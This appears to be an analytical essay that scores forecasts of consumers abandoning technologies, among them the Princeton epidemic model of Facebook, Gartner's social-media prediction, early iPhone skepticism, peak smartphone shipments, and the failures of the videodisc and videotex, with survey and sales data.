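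The number of users changes each week by the number who join minus the number who leave. The students later found values close to β = 0.03 and ν = 0.05 for Facebook. With these values, in a population of 100 with 50 potential users, 40 users and 10 leavers, 0.6 people join each week and 0.2 leave, so the network grows. Once there are 20 potential users, 34 users and 46 leavers, only 0.2 join each week and 0.8 leave, so it shrinks.

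Companies seldom publish weekly user counts, so Cannarella and Spechler used the number of Google searches for a network's name instead. They argued that searches measure activity better than registrations do, because people with dormant accounts don't search. They first tried the model on MySpace, which had already risen and collapsed. The standard epidemic model fitted searches for MySpace poorly. A version in which leaving was contagious cut the total squared error by about 75 percent, but this result came from one network whose whole history they could already see.

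In early October 2012, Google searches for "Facebook" jumped by about 20 percent in under a week and stayed high. Cannarella and Spechler blamed an update to Google's search software and multiplied every later reading by 0.804 before fitting their curve. Searches for "Twitter" showed a smaller jump at the same time, which gave this explanation some support. But they knew of no public explanation of how the update could have changed the counts, and according to the headline of the article they cited, it affected 0.3 percent of English-language searches. Searches for Facebook declined during 2013 with or without the adjustment, since multiplying by a constant cannot turn a rise into a fall, but the adjustment made 2013 look much lower relative to 2012. If the jump was real, search interest after October 2012 was about a quarter higher than the curve they fitted.

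The best-fitting curve fell to 20 percent of its peak in December 2014 according to the paper's text, or January 2015 according to its table. Cannarella and Spechler also considered curves with up to 15 percent more error, which put the date between July 2014 and February 2016. Their conclusion stated the forecast more loosely, saying Facebook would lose 80 percent of its peak users "between 2015 and 2017". Newspapers used 2017, a later date than any curve in the paper gave. Language Log's *The pending demise of Facebook (and Princeton)* lists the headlines, among them the Guardian's "Facebook will lose 80% of users by 2017".

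### Why every network in the model empties

In the model, the number of users can settle only at zero. The number of leavers grows by ν × I × R ÷ N each week, where I is the number of users, R is the number of leavers, N is the population and ν is a positive constant that sets how fast people leave. Leavers therefore increase whenever the network has at least one user and one leaver, and no term in the equations brings anybody back. If the number of users held at 50 in a population of 100, with 20 people already gone, at least one person would leave every two weeks, and within two years there would be nobody left to replace them.

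Cannarella and Spechler wrote that, under their model, all networks eventually decline. The one exception is when nobody refuses to join at the start, in which case the whole population joins and stays forever.

The fitted curve for Facebook begins in 2004 with about two refusers per million people. Once nearly everyone has joined, a ν of 0.0498 per week makes the ratio of leavers to users double every 14 weeks. After almost 21 doublings, or five and a half years, leavers outnumber users by four to one, an 80 percent loss. Counting from the middle of 2009, when the curve reaches about half its full size, that loss falls around the start of 2015. In the version with the earliest collapse, one refuser per billion people is enough to start it.

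*Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks* (Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam, 2016) proves that the infectious-recovery model always ends in complete abandonment. The paper then lets some leavers become willing to rejoin, at a rate α, and with that change the network can settle at a share of the population equal to α ÷ ν. If ν is 0.05 and 4 percent of leavers become willing again each week, 80 percent of the population are users in the long run.

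In their simulations, the growth phase looked practically the same whether or not users who left could return, and the curves separated only near the peak. A network's growth is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will last. Cannarella and Spechler had about one year of falling searches to work from, and the rest of their forecast came from assuming that users who leave never return.

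A model that allows for users returning can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues describe one, by Zhu and others, that predicted an early downturn for two Chinese networks, Renren and Sina Weibo. Renren did decline, and its owner sold it in 2018, but Weibo's user base later more than doubled.

### Facebook's reply and its users

Three Facebook data scientists responded within a week with a parody called "Debunking Princeton". They applied the same reasoning to Google searches for Princeton and concluded that the university would have no students by 2021. Searches for "air" were also falling, so they predicted that the planet would run out of air by 2060. According to The Register's *Facebook debunks Princeton's STUDY OF DOOM in epic comeback* (2014), they ended by admitting that they didn't expect Princeton or the air to disappear soon.

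City A.M.'s *No Facebook, you haven't just debunked Princeton* objected that Facebook's joke made a fair point about extrapolation in general but missed the point of the Princeton paper. That seems right, since people don't need Google to get air, but many did use it to reach Facebook. Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study* (2014) made a better objection to the paper, explaining that early users had typed "Facebook" or "Facebook login" into Google, while most now opened an app on their phones. Facebook's accounts support this. In December 2013, 556 million of its 757 million daily users used a mobile device at least some of the time, up 49 percent in a year. Searches could fall because people had a more convenient way to use Facebook.

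Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, reported the user counts below in its results for 2013 (Meta), 2014 (Facebook, 2015), 2015 (Meta) and 2017 (Facebook, 2018), and on an investor call (Meta, 2026).

| Date | Monthly users | Daily users | Daily as share of monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 1.23 billion | 757 million | 62 percent |
| December 2014 | 1.39 billion | 890 million | 64 percent |
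| December 2015 | 1.59 billion | 1.04 billion | 65 percent |
| December 2017 | 2.13 billion | 1.40 billion | 66 percent |
| End of 2025 | No regular figure | More than 2 billion | |

Assuming a peak of 1.23 billion monthly users, the best-fit curve predicted that Facebook would have about 250 million at the end of 2014. It had more than five times as many. Cannarella and Spechler worried about dormant accounts, but these don't explain the error, because the share of monthly users who came back daily also rose. Facebook counts its own users and has an incentive to overstate the total, but no plausible miscount is large enough to account for the gap. The forecast was wrong at the best-fit date, at the latest date in the paper's range and in 2017, the date newspapers gave.

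Time spent on Facebook did fall in 2017, when the company began showing fewer viral videos. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company's changes had cut time spent there by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. A forecaster who saw only the time figures could have mistaken the effect of the company's decision for boredom among users.

### Gartner's forecast for 2025

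In December 2023, Gartner (2023) predicted that worsening quality would drive half of consumers to "abandon or significantly limit" their interactions with social media by 2025. Of the 263 consumers it had surveyed that summer, 53 percent thought social media had decayed compared with either one or five years earlier. They blamed misinformation, toxic users and bots.

Even if Gartner drew its sample of 263 at random, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. The bigger weakness is that Gartner asked about quality, and people often keep using a service they think has gotten worse. Emily Weiss, the Gartner researcher who presented the forecast, said consumers were "actively trying" to limit their use, but this is also a stated attitude rather than a measure of use.

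The forecast has a number and a year, but Gartner did not define "significantly limit", name a country or make clear whether "by 2025" meant the beginning or the end of that year. Researchers could test the forecast by comparing the same people's social media use in late 2023 and late 2025, preferably as logged by their phones, and counting how many cut it by more than a set amount, such as one-third. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

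Surveys can at least test the half of the forecast about abandonment, and by mid-2025 hardly anyone had abandoned social media. The market research firm GWI surveys internet users aged 16 and over in 54 countries. According to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, 96.9 percent of them had used at least one social platform in the previous month. The average was 6.75 platforms, about the same as two years before.

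Average time spent on social media is a rougher test of the part of the forecast about cutting back. If half of users cut their time by a third and the rest changed nothing, the average would fall by 17 percent. GWI found a fall of almost 10 percent across the developed world over the two years to the end of 2024, and Gartner made its forecast halfway through that period. In North America, the average rose. If half of Americans had cut back by a third, the other half must have increased their use by more than a third. That is possible, but there is no other evidence for it.

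Gartner's forecast is wrong on the lenient score, because even lenient scoring holds it to its own figure of 50 percent. It has no strict score, because "interactions" could mean posting and replying, and people do seem to post less. The Financial Times reported in 2025, from GWI's surveys, that the shares of people using social platforms to keep up with friends, express themselves or meet new people had each fallen by over a quarter in about ten years. A forecast that people would keep watching but stop taking part might have done quite well.

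### Whether time spent has peaked

GWI's finding about time spent on social media became widely known through a 2025 Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times, which reported that use peaked in 2022 and has declined since. GWI had surveyed 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. At the end of 2024, people aged 16 and over in the developed world spent an average of 2 hours and 20 minutes a day on social platforms. This was almost 10 percent less than in 2022, which implies a peak of about 2 hours and 35 minutes. The columnist argued that the decline was more than the end of a temporary rise in use during the pandemic, because use had risen and fallen smoothly over more than a decade.

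Teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users, cut back the most, and few of them were newcomers, so an influx of lighter users doesn't explain these figures well. This makes the finding stronger evidence of a real change in behavior than the fall in microwave sales was.

North America is a large exception. Time spent on social media was still climbing there, and by 2024 it was 15 percent higher than in Europe. Meta reported that at the end of 2025 Americans were spending over 30 percent more time than a year earlier watching Reels, Instagram's short videos. Meta's figures cover one feature and come from a company addressing its investors, but they are consistent with GWI's survey.

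British diary data show social media use rising, while GWI's survey found it falling. *Has Social Media Usage Really Peaked?*, by the British media agency the7stars, cites TouchPoints, an advertising industry study in which people keep a diary of their media use for a week. Average daily use rose from 77 minutes to 92 in 2025, a one-year gain about as large as the drop GWI found over two years. The agency suggests that the methods explain some of the conflict, since GWI asks people about their habits and TouchPoints has them record each day as it happens.

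A diary should be less affected by bad memory than a questionnaire, but people who open an app for thirty seconds at a time may not record it. The two sources also differ in time and place, since TouchPoints measured Britain in 2025, after GWI's series for the column had ended. Use could have risen in Britain while falling across the rest of Europe. A jump of nearly 20 percent in one year is large for a habit that most adults already have, so it would be sensible to wait for another round before treating it as a trend. The agency also reports that over-55s in Britain are still increasing their use, while younger people may be dropping some apps and spending longer on others.

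Measured use also depends on how social media is defined. According to DataReportal, GWI's respondents spent a little over an hour a day on networks such as Facebook and X, or about 2 hours and 40 minutes when video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok are included. Someone who switches from Facebook to YouTube spends less time on social media by the narrower definition, but perhaps not by the broader one. The 2 hours and 40 minutes also doesn't show a recovery from the column's 2 hours and 20 minutes, because it covers 54 countries in 2025, while the column's figure covers the developed world in 2024.

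Counts of accounts show no peak. Kemp (2026), the analyst behind DataReportal, puts the world total at 5.79 billion "user identities" in April 2026, which is 5.4 percent more than a year earlier and more than double the 2.27 billion of October 2015. He says that claims about the death of social media have no basis in reliable data. He is right about adoption, since 93.8 percent of GWI's respondents had visited a social network in the past month. The growth rate is less certain, because Kemp's total rose by 294 million in a year in which his count of internet users rose by only 59 million. He notes that late reporting explains some of the gap, and duplicate or false accounts may explain more.

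The number of social media accounts can grow while time per person falls. If the number of users grew by 5 percent a year for two years, and the time each spent fell by 10 percent over the same two years, total time would be 1.05 × 1.05 × 0.9, or about 99 percent, of what it was. The column's claim that social media use has peaked is therefore best read as a claim about the average adult in rich countries outside North America. That claim had held for two years when the column appeared, but a forecast can't be credited with a decline that had already happened, so its score depends on what GWI finds in later years.

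An apparent peak in use can be short-lived. Meta reported that the number of people using at least one of its apps daily fell slightly, to 3.56 billion, in March 2026 (Meta, 2026). The number rose to 3.60 billion by June (Meta) and averaged 3.64 billion in the third quarter (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

### Forecasts for single platforms

Forecasts of decline have been right more often about particular networks than about social media as a whole. MySpace had 75.9 million monthly visits in the United States at its peak in 2008 and had faded into obscurity by 2011. The media company News Corp bought it for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for $35 million in 2011. Anyone who forecast in 2008 that its users would leave was right. Cannarella and Spechler fitted their MySpace curve three years after the decline, so it was not a forecast.

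Their evidence about young people was stronger. They cited reports from 2013 that Facebook was losing some of its younger users, including the company's own call with investors that autumn. This was the start of a long decline in the United States, where Pew Research Center surveys found that 71 percent of teenagers used Facebook in 2014–15 and 32 percent in 2022. They wrongly took the loss of young users as the start of the whole network's collapse, but Facebook gained older users and users in other countries much faster than it lost American teenagers. Many of those teenagers went to Instagram, which Facebook had bought in 2012.

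Government action may now limit young people's use more than boredom does. In August 2026 Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 American states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Veiga reports that Meta agreed to take steps to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in accounts suited to their age. These measures only partly block young people's use.

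The best-worded forecast was eMarketer's *Twitter Will Lose More than 32 Million Users Worldwide by 2024*, published in December 2022, weeks after Elon Musk bought the company. It gave a starting figure of 368.4 million monthly users and predicted a drop of nearly 4 percent in 2023 and another 5 percent in 2024, which works out at about 336 million. The forecasters explicitly assumed that technical faults and offensive content would drive people away. They expected the steepest losses in the United States, where IT World Canada's *Twitter to lose more than 32 million users worldwide by 2024* gives a forecast of 50.5 million users for 2024. They did not predict collapse. eMarketer's *Twitter to lose more than 30 million users* quotes their analyst Jasmine Enberg as saying it was "not time to write Twitter’s obituary yet".

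Even so, the forecast is hard to score. Musk took the company private, so it no longer files public accounts. MediaPost's *Projection* reports that he claimed a record 259.4 million daily users in November 2022, up from the 237.8 million that Twitter had reported for the second quarter. He counted daily users who could see advertisements, while eMarketer estimated monthly users. A later eMarketer estimate would use the right measure, but eMarketer would then be judging its own forecast.

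| Forecast | Date | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook at 20 percent of its peak by December 2014 (Cannarella and Spechler) | January 2014 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Facebook will lose 80 percent of its users by 2017 (newspapers) | January 2014 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Facebook is losing its younger users (reports cited by Cannarella and Spechler) | 2013 | Right, in the US | Right |
| Twitter will lose 32 million users by 2024 (eMarketer) | December 2022 | No verdict | No verdict |
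| Half of consumers will abandon or sharply limit social media by 2025 (Gartner) | December 2023 | No verdict | Wrong |
| Time spent peaked in 2022 (Financial Times) | 2025 | No verdict yet | No verdict yet |

A social network can lose its users without anyone giving up social media. The average online adult uses nearly seven platforms a month, so someone who drops one still has about six. A Language Log reader made this point in 2014, guessing that most former MySpace users were still "infected" with one network or another. Cannarella and Spechler's third group does not separate people who gave up on social networks from people who moved to a rival.

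Cooney and colleagues describe a study by Tanaka and others that applied the same equations to Japan, where Facebook was displacing a local network called Mixi. Tanaka's group let I stand for Mixi's users and R for Facebook's, so leaving Mixi meant switching to Facebook. In the equations, Mixi still loses all its users. But I + R, the number of people using either network, includes everyone except the potential users in S, and S can only shrink. Under this interpretation, the model that predicted the end of Facebook implies that the number of people on social networks never falls.

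## Smartphones

Before the iPhone went on sale and made smartphones popular, forecasters predicted that it would fail. Apple announced it in January 2007 and began selling it in the United States that June, for $499 or $599 with a two-year contract. It had a touchscreen and no physical keyboard.

### The iPhone forecasts of 2007

In January 2007 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, raised both of the usual objections to the iPhone, calling it the most expensive phone in the world and adding that "it doesn't appeal to business customers because it doesn't have a keyboard" (Elmer-DeWitt 2008, *Dumb iPhone predictions*). In April he told USA Today that the iPhone had "no chance" of winning a significant share of the market (Lieberman 2007). He put Apple's likely share at 2 or 3 percent of the 1.3 billion phones sold each year, or 26 to 39 million phones.

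For a while Ballmer's forecast was right, or even too generous to Apple. Apple reported selling about 14 million iPhones in 2008, 25 million in 2009 and 47 million in 2010. But he set no deadline, so the strict score uses the latest data. The market research firm IDC (2026) counted 247.8 million iPhones in 2025, or 19 percent of Ballmer's figure of 1.3 billion phones.

Ballmer also compared two business models in the interview, saying he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60, 70 or 80 percent of phones than Apple's small share. Google's Android did reach that level. 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026, in Chinese) reports an IDC forecast that Android will run on 660 million of the 953 million smartphones shipped in 2027, or 69 percent. Microsoft's phone software had practically vanished by 2017.

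Richard Sprague, a Microsoft employee, made a forecast that was much easier to check. *Snap Judgments! The Early iPhone Skepticism* (McCracken, 2010) reprints his blog posts of January 2007, in which he predicted that Apple would not sell "anywhere near" the 10 million iPhones that Steve Jobs, its chief executive, expected to sell in 2008. He asked readers to come back in two years to check. Apple shipped its ten millionth iPhone of 2008 by October. Sprague also wrote that users would demand a physical keyboard within a day. Apple never added one, and other manufacturers eventually dropped theirs.

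The Bloomberg columnist Matthew Lynn wrote that Apple would sell a few to its fans but that "the iPhone won't make a long-term mark on the industry". Neil Mawston of the research firm Strategy Analytics was more careful, saying in Marketing Week's *iPhone will only create niche market says mobile expert* (June 2007) that Apple would be a niche player "for a good few years yet" and was unlikely to get beyond 1 or 2 percent of the market. His forecast held worldwide until 2009.

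Ballmer later blamed his mistake on the price. In 2016 he said that $600 or $700 had been too high and that Apple's innovation was to get the cost built into the monthly phone bill (MacRumors 2016). This only partly explains his mistake, because in 2007 he had called the iPhone "a $500 subsidized item". Lynn also knew about subsidies, but thought Apple would be bad at negotiating with the networks. Neither of them allowed for how quickly the product would change. Apple cut the price by $200 within months, and in July 2008 it released a new model from $199 with a contract and opened a store for other companies' apps. McCracken similarly argues that it is risky to forecast the failure of an expensive phone without apps, because the manufacturer can lower the price and allow outside developers to make apps.

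Parks Associates' *Apple® iPhone May Struggle Initially to Cross the Chasm* (2007) considered only what people would do at the announced price. In its survey of 2,000 American internet users, 3 percent had a strong interest in buying an iPhone at $499.99 with a two-year contract. America had roughly 160 million adult internet users at the time, so 3 percent would be nearly 5 million buyers. Apple sold 3.7 million iPhones by the end of 2007, most of them in the United States. The survey was a reasonable guide to the first six months but not to the next ten years, a limit the firm more or less conceded by repeatedly using the word "initially".

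A larger survey that summer, Universal McCann's *Anytime, Anyplace* (2007), asked 10,000 people in 21 countries a vaguer question, whether they liked the idea of one portable device for all their needs. Only 31 percent of Americans completely agreed, compared with 79 percent of Mexicans. The advertising agency concluded that there was "no real need for a convergent product" in the United States, Germany or Japan, because people in rich countries could afford several gadgets and would prefer them. About nine in ten American adults now own a smartphone.

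Like other lists of bad predictions, these quotations are a biased sample. Elmer-DeWitt took his from a fan site's collection of the dumbest remarks about the phone, and such collections leave out correct forecasts. One commenter on McCracken's article, for example, recalled writing on the day of the announcement that Apple would "sell a ton".

### Half of smartphone users expected the end of smartphones

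In December 2015 the Swedish telecoms manufacturer Ericsson (2015) reported that half of smartphone users expected smartphones to be "things of the past" within five years. It said artificial intelligence would let people talk to objects without a screen.

News reports often gave the sample as 100,000 people. The Local's *Swedes predict death of smartphone in five years* wrote that Ericsson had "quizzed more than 100,000 customers" in Sweden and 39 other countries. But Ericsson ConsumerLab's *10 Hot Consumer Trends 2016* (2015) explains that 100,000 is the number of interviews across its whole research program each year. Its findings on AI and screens came from a separate online survey, conducted in October 2015, of 6,649 iPhone and Android users in 13 large cities. ITPro's *Will AI surpass smartphones in five years?* gave the correct number. None of the 13 cities is in Sweden, so the Swedes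 in The Local's headline almost certainly did not take this survey.

The smaller sample is still large enough that, if Ericsson had drawn it at random, the margin of error would be little more than 1 percentage point. Its narrowness is a bigger problem. By Ericsson's own estimate, it represented 68 million city dwellers, equal to about 2 percent of the world's smartphone subscriptions at the time. But even a perfect sample of all smartphone users would not have made the forecast correct, because the users' own beliefs were wrong.

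The five-year forecast period ended in late 2020. Manufacturers shipped about 1.29 billion smartphones that year and 1.35 billion in 2021. Pew Research Center found that 85 percent of American adults owned a smartphone in early 2021, up from 68 percent in 2015. By Ericsson's own count, smartphone subscriptions worldwide rose from a little over 3 billion in 2015 to more than 6 billion in 2021, and have since reached about 7 billion.

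More than half of the same people thought holographic screens would be mainstream by 2020. By then, 55 percent also expected their own homes to have built-in sensors to detect mold and leaks, and 85 percent expected wearable electronic assistants to be commonplace. Smartwatches arguably made that last prediction true. These people seem to have predicted the end of the smartphone because they overestimated how fast new things arrive in general. Their prediction was hardly a forecast of rejection, since they expected something better to replace the phone.

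The respondents were much better informed about their own preferences. Thirty-one percent wanted a phone with a 7- or 8-inch screen and another 30 percent wanted 6 inches, when most big phones had screens smaller than 6 inches. Screens of 6 inches or more are now standard. Rebecka Cedering Ångström of Ericsson told The Local that the company had not studied the technology and that "this is just what consumers think".

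Consumers know whether a product annoys them and roughly what they would pay for it, but they have no special knowledge of when engineers will produce a replacement or what billions of other people will do. Parks Associates asked people whether they would buy a particular phone at a particular price, and their answers were about right for half a year. Ericsson asked people about the whole world in five years' time. A survey in which half of users say a technology is on its way out is therefore better evidence of how they feel about the technology than of whether it will disappear.

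### Peak shipments and growing use

By 2018 the evidence for a peak came from sales. Gartner (2018) reported that smartphone sales in the last quarter of 2017 were 5.6 percent lower than a year earlier, the first such fall since it began counting in 2004. It partly blamed a shortage of good, very cheap smartphones for people upgrading from simpler phones. In *The number of smartphones shipped between 2016 and 2017 was virtually unchanged* (2018), the World Economic Forum put shipments at 1,473 million in 2016 and 1,472 million in 2017, and asked whether things would "start going downhill from here".

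They did. The table gives IDC's first count for each year, rounded, and, where available, Pew's figure for the share of American adults who own a smartphone.

| Year | Smartphones shipped worldwide, billions | American adults with a smartphone |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.43 | 68 percent |
| 2016 | 1.47 | 77 percent |
| 2017 | 1.47 | |
| 2018 | 1.40 | 77 percent |
| 2019 | 1.37 | 81 percent |
| 2020 | 1.29 | |
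| 2021 | 1.35 | 85 percent |
| 2022 | 1.21 | |
| 2023 | 1.17 | 90 percent |
| 2024 | 1.24 | 91 percent |
| 2025 | 1.26 | |
| 2026 | 1.09 (forecast) | |

A forecast in 2018 that smartphone shipments had peaked would have been right for the eight years since. IDC's *Smartphones Hit Pivotal Stage as Worldwide Shipment Volumes Decline 0.5% in 2017*, published in February 2018, instead forecast a return to growth and shipments of 1.68 billion in 2022, about 39 percent more than the actual number.

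Yearly smartphone shipments fell by a fifth between 2016 and 2023, but American ownership rose by 13 percentage points, so the fall did not mean that people were giving up smartphones. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, reported in 2023 that 54 percent of the world's people, about 4.3 billion, owned one. By then most sales in rich countries were replacements, and owners who keep each phone longer buy fewer, as with microwave ovens. IDC also leaves refurbished phones out of its count, so a second-hand phone can add a user without adding a shipment.

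| Forecast | Date | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple will sell nowhere near 10 million iPhones in 2008 (Sprague) | January 2007 | Wrong | Wrong |
| The iPhone won't make a long-term mark (Lynn) | January 2007 | Wrong | Wrong |
| The iPhone will get no significant market share (Ballmer) | April 2007 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Apple will be a niche player for a good few years (Mawston) | June 2007 | No verdict | Right, until 2009 |
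| Smartphones will be gone in five years (half of Ericsson's respondents) | October 2015 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Shipments will grow to 1.68 billion by 2022 (IDC) | February 2018 | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Peak smartphone", meaning yearly shipments | 2018 | Right so far | Right so far |
| "Peak smartphone", meaning use | 2018 | Wrong | Wrong |

### The fall of 2026

Smartphone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, the largest drop on record (IDC, *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). The drop has little to do with what buyers want. AI data centers need huge amounts of memory, and IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already placed take up about half of the world's capacity to make the two main kinds of memory chip. Phone makers are paying more for the rest.

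Even IDC did not foresee the size of this decline a year ahead. It first expected shipments to grow 1.2 percent in 2026, then to fall slightly, according to TelecomLead's *Global smartphone shipments to decline 0.9% in 2026*. *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) lowered IDC's forecast in February, and *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) had lowered it again by August. The latest figure is a fall of 14 percent, followed by 12.6 percent in 2027, according to Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

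IDC expects manufacturers to ship 953 million smartphones in 2027, about 314 million fewer than in 2025, and phones priced below $200 account for the whole decline. It expects shipments of those phones to fall by 353 million, from 533 million to about 180 million. Shipments of more expensive phones would rise by about 40 million, though partly because price increases push some models over the $200 line. IDC also expects the industry's revenue to grow slightly in 2027, which would be unlikely if buyers had turned against smartphones.

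The chip shortage could still slow adoption. People who have never owned a smartphone mostly live in poorer countries and would usually start with a cheap one. IDC expects only a small recovery in 2028, to 982 million phones, according to 凤凰网. If the shortage stalls ownership in those countries, a forecaster who predicted saturation could appear to be right.

### Simple phones, school bans and age limits

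Forecasts that people will turn away from smartphones now often cite the revival of simple phones, which make calls and send texts but run few apps or none. People who buy one instead of a smartphone are rejecting smartphones, so this is the trend to measure. Counterpoint Research, a firm that tracks phone sales, expected Americans to buy 2.8 million simple phones in 2023, about 2 percent of the phones sold in the United States. Judging from Pew's surveys, the share of American adults with a cellphone but no smartphone fell from 15 percent in 2019 to 7 percent in 2024. Any young people switching back are too few to offset the older people switching to smartphones. Pew's figures would leave out people who buy a simple phone for weekends and keep their smartphone, but those people haven't abandoned smartphones.

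Sales of simple phones may well rise in 2027 because cheap smartphones have become scarce. If the rise comes from countries where buyers can't afford smartphones, it would be weak evidence of disenchantment with them.

School bans are spreading much faster than simple phones. UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, counted 79 education systems with some kind of ban by the end of 2024, about 40 percent of the world's total. Institutions impose these bans, which limit when children use phones without changing whether they own them. In a 2025 study, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues at the University of Birmingham compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools. Pupils at schools with strict rules spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but their total use was not significantly different. The study compared different schools at a single point in time, so the strict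 schools may have had heavier users to begin with.

Age limits mostly apply to social media. Since December 2025 Australia has required large platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts, but a 15-year-old there can still own a smartphone. Pew found in 2024 that 95 percent of American teenagers had a smartphone or access to one. If bans and age limits change children's habits, the first sign should be a fall in that figure or a rise in the age at which children get their first phone.

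The forecast that something else will replace the smartphone has also returned. Pekka Lundmark, then chief executive of the telecoms company Nokia, said in 2022 that by 2030 the smartphone would no longer be the most common interface, and that many of its functions would be built into our bodies. Unlike most forecasters, he gave a date, but scoring his forecast will require deciding before 2030 whether "most common" means the device most people own or the one they spend the most time using.

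## Technologies that consumers did reject

Smartphones, microwave ovens and Facebook remained in use despite forecasts that people would give them up. Lists of bad predictions leave out the many products that never found enough buyers. *When Media Are New* (Carey and Elton, 2010) cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of the 30,000 consumer products launched each year fail. Carey and Elton add that few detailed accounts of failures exist, partly because the people responsible often try to hide the evidence. Two expensive failures of the 1980s, the videodisc player and home videotex, are better documented than most.

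### The videodisc player

A videodisc player showed films from a disc on a television set. RCA, then the biggest American brand of color television, began selling its version in March 1981 for $499.95. It read a grooved plastic disc with a stylus, much like a record player, and could not record. RCA forecast sales of 200,000 players by the end of the year, according to *Videodisc* (1982), a collection of reports from the trade newsletter Television Digest. The company also expected 30 to 50 percent of American homes to have a player within ten years, according to CED Magic's *RCA SelectaVision VideoDisc FAQ*, a collector's history.

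RCA sold about half as many videodisc players as it had aimed to in 1981, and fewer than 500,000 by the end of 1983. It stopped making them in April 1984. All manufacturers together had made about 750,000 players, enough for less than 1 percent of American homes. RCA spent about $580 million, according to *Player, video*, a catalog entry from the Canadian museum Ingenium.

The videocassette recorder (VCR) was the main cause. It had been on sale since 1975 and could record television programs as well as play films. Early in 1981 shops were advertising simple VCRs for $600 to $700, and occasionally for as little as $499, so a household could get a machine that did both for a little more than the price of a disc player. Carey and Elton write that VCRs were already much cheaper than disc players by then, which is inconsistent with these prices. RCA's market research had also ignored rental, and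 people who could rent a film on cassette had less reason to buy it on disc.

People who bought a player used it heavily. RCA had expected each owner to buy 8 discs a year and had to raise the figure to about 26. But in the autumn of 1981 Television Digest ran the headline "Video buffs dominate CED buyers" (CED was RCA's name for its system). These few owners' enthusiasm was a poor guide to what other households would do.

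Some people in the industry had doubts before the launch. John Welch, who was about to become chairman of General Electric, said in January 1981 that the company's research showed people wanted VCRs "overwhelmingly for time-shift", which means recording a program to watch it later. He thought cheap discs might change that, and General Electric planned to sell disc players anyway. Sony opposed videodiscs for consumers, but it sold VCRs, so it had a reason to talk down a rival. Bernie Mitchell, president of the electronics firm Advent, dismissed RCA's player as "a genuine toy, not a mainstream breakthrough". He was right about RCA's player, but he also called a competing laser videodisc the most important product of the decade. Americans bought even fewer of those players. Brands that made up 87 percent of American color television sales had committed to one videodisc system or another.

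### Home videotex

Videotex services sent pages of news, shopping, banking and messages down a telephone line to a screen in the home. The British Post Office launched the first of them, Prestel, in 1979, and in its early years businesses accounted for about 90 percent of its use. Two American newspaper publishers followed, Knight-Ridder with Viewtron in Florida in 1983 and Times Mirror with Gateway in California in 1984. Carey and Elton collected six forecasts from the early and mid-1980s of how many American households would have videotex in 1990. The median forecast was about 9 million, and the actual number was about 1 million, or 1 percent of households.

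Viewtron's customers had to rent or buy a terminal that had no other use. It sold for $900 at first and later for $600, and it tied up the telephone and the television. A year after the launch, Viewtron had 2,700 subscribers, according to Poynter (2003), and many who tried its banking service stopped using it. Gateway's former managing editor said in AJR's *The Videotex Debacle* (1994) that roughly 60 percent of Gateway's subscribers left every month. If all of them were equally likely to leave, only 6 of every 100 would remain after three months. To stay at 3,000 subscribers, about the number it had when it closed, Gateway would have had to sign up 1,800 new ones a month.

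Many who left blamed the price, since some bills came to more than $50 a month. They also disliked the keypad and the advertisements, whose elaborate graphics took a long time to load over slow modems. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times, in *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service*, that there were cheaper and easier ways to do the same things. People could already read a newspaper, order from a catalog by telephone and use a cash machine.

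Both services closed in 1986, although Viewtron was growing fast. *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that Viewtron went from about 3,000 subscribers to more than 20,000 in its last six months, after it opened to owners of personal computers. It was still losing money, and its two corporate backers had already spent more than $50 million. A forecaster who looked only at subscriber numbers would have expected it to survive.

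In the early 1980s, researchers showed theater audiences a simulated home banking and shopping service, and the results indicated that a majority of consumers would readily subscribe. Several large corporations launched such services because of this study, but the public showed very little interest. This case suggests that favorable survey answers are a poor guide to behavior, as hostile answers seem to be in the earlier cases where people kept using products they disapproved of.

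### Who saw the failures coming

Carey and Elton know of no published forecast that a new media product would fail. The technology writer Jim Taylor made a private one, which appears in DVD Demystified's *Jim's Predictions*, a list he kept of his own forecasts. In November 1986 he predicted that CD-i, an interactive compact disc system from the Dutch company Philips, would "never succeed other than in niches". Philips abandoned it in 1998. The list also includes predictions that proved wrong, such as one in 1990 that rap would die out in two years.

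Forecasts of failure are rare partly because the people who buy forecasts are usually promoting the product and need to impress investors and suppliers. Carey and Elton know of several cases in which a sponsor suppressed a cautious result. *Commercial Forecasters Continuing Erroneous, Conservative DVR Forecasts* (Klopfenstein, 2005) makes a similar point about research firms, which can sell a report called "The Sky Is Falling" more easily than one called "More of the Status Quo". However, the paper criticizes forecasts for digital video recorders for being too low.

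Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, points out that two common forecasting methods, which compare a product with earlier successes or with household budgets, assume that it will succeed. They can therefore only show the most it might sell. Suppose a product has an 80 percent chance of success, and would sell 100 units if it succeeded and none if it failed. Average sales would be 80 units, but actual sales will be either 100 or 0. A forecast of 100 ignores the risk of failure, while a forecast of 80 accounts for the risk but doesn't show that the product might sell nothing.

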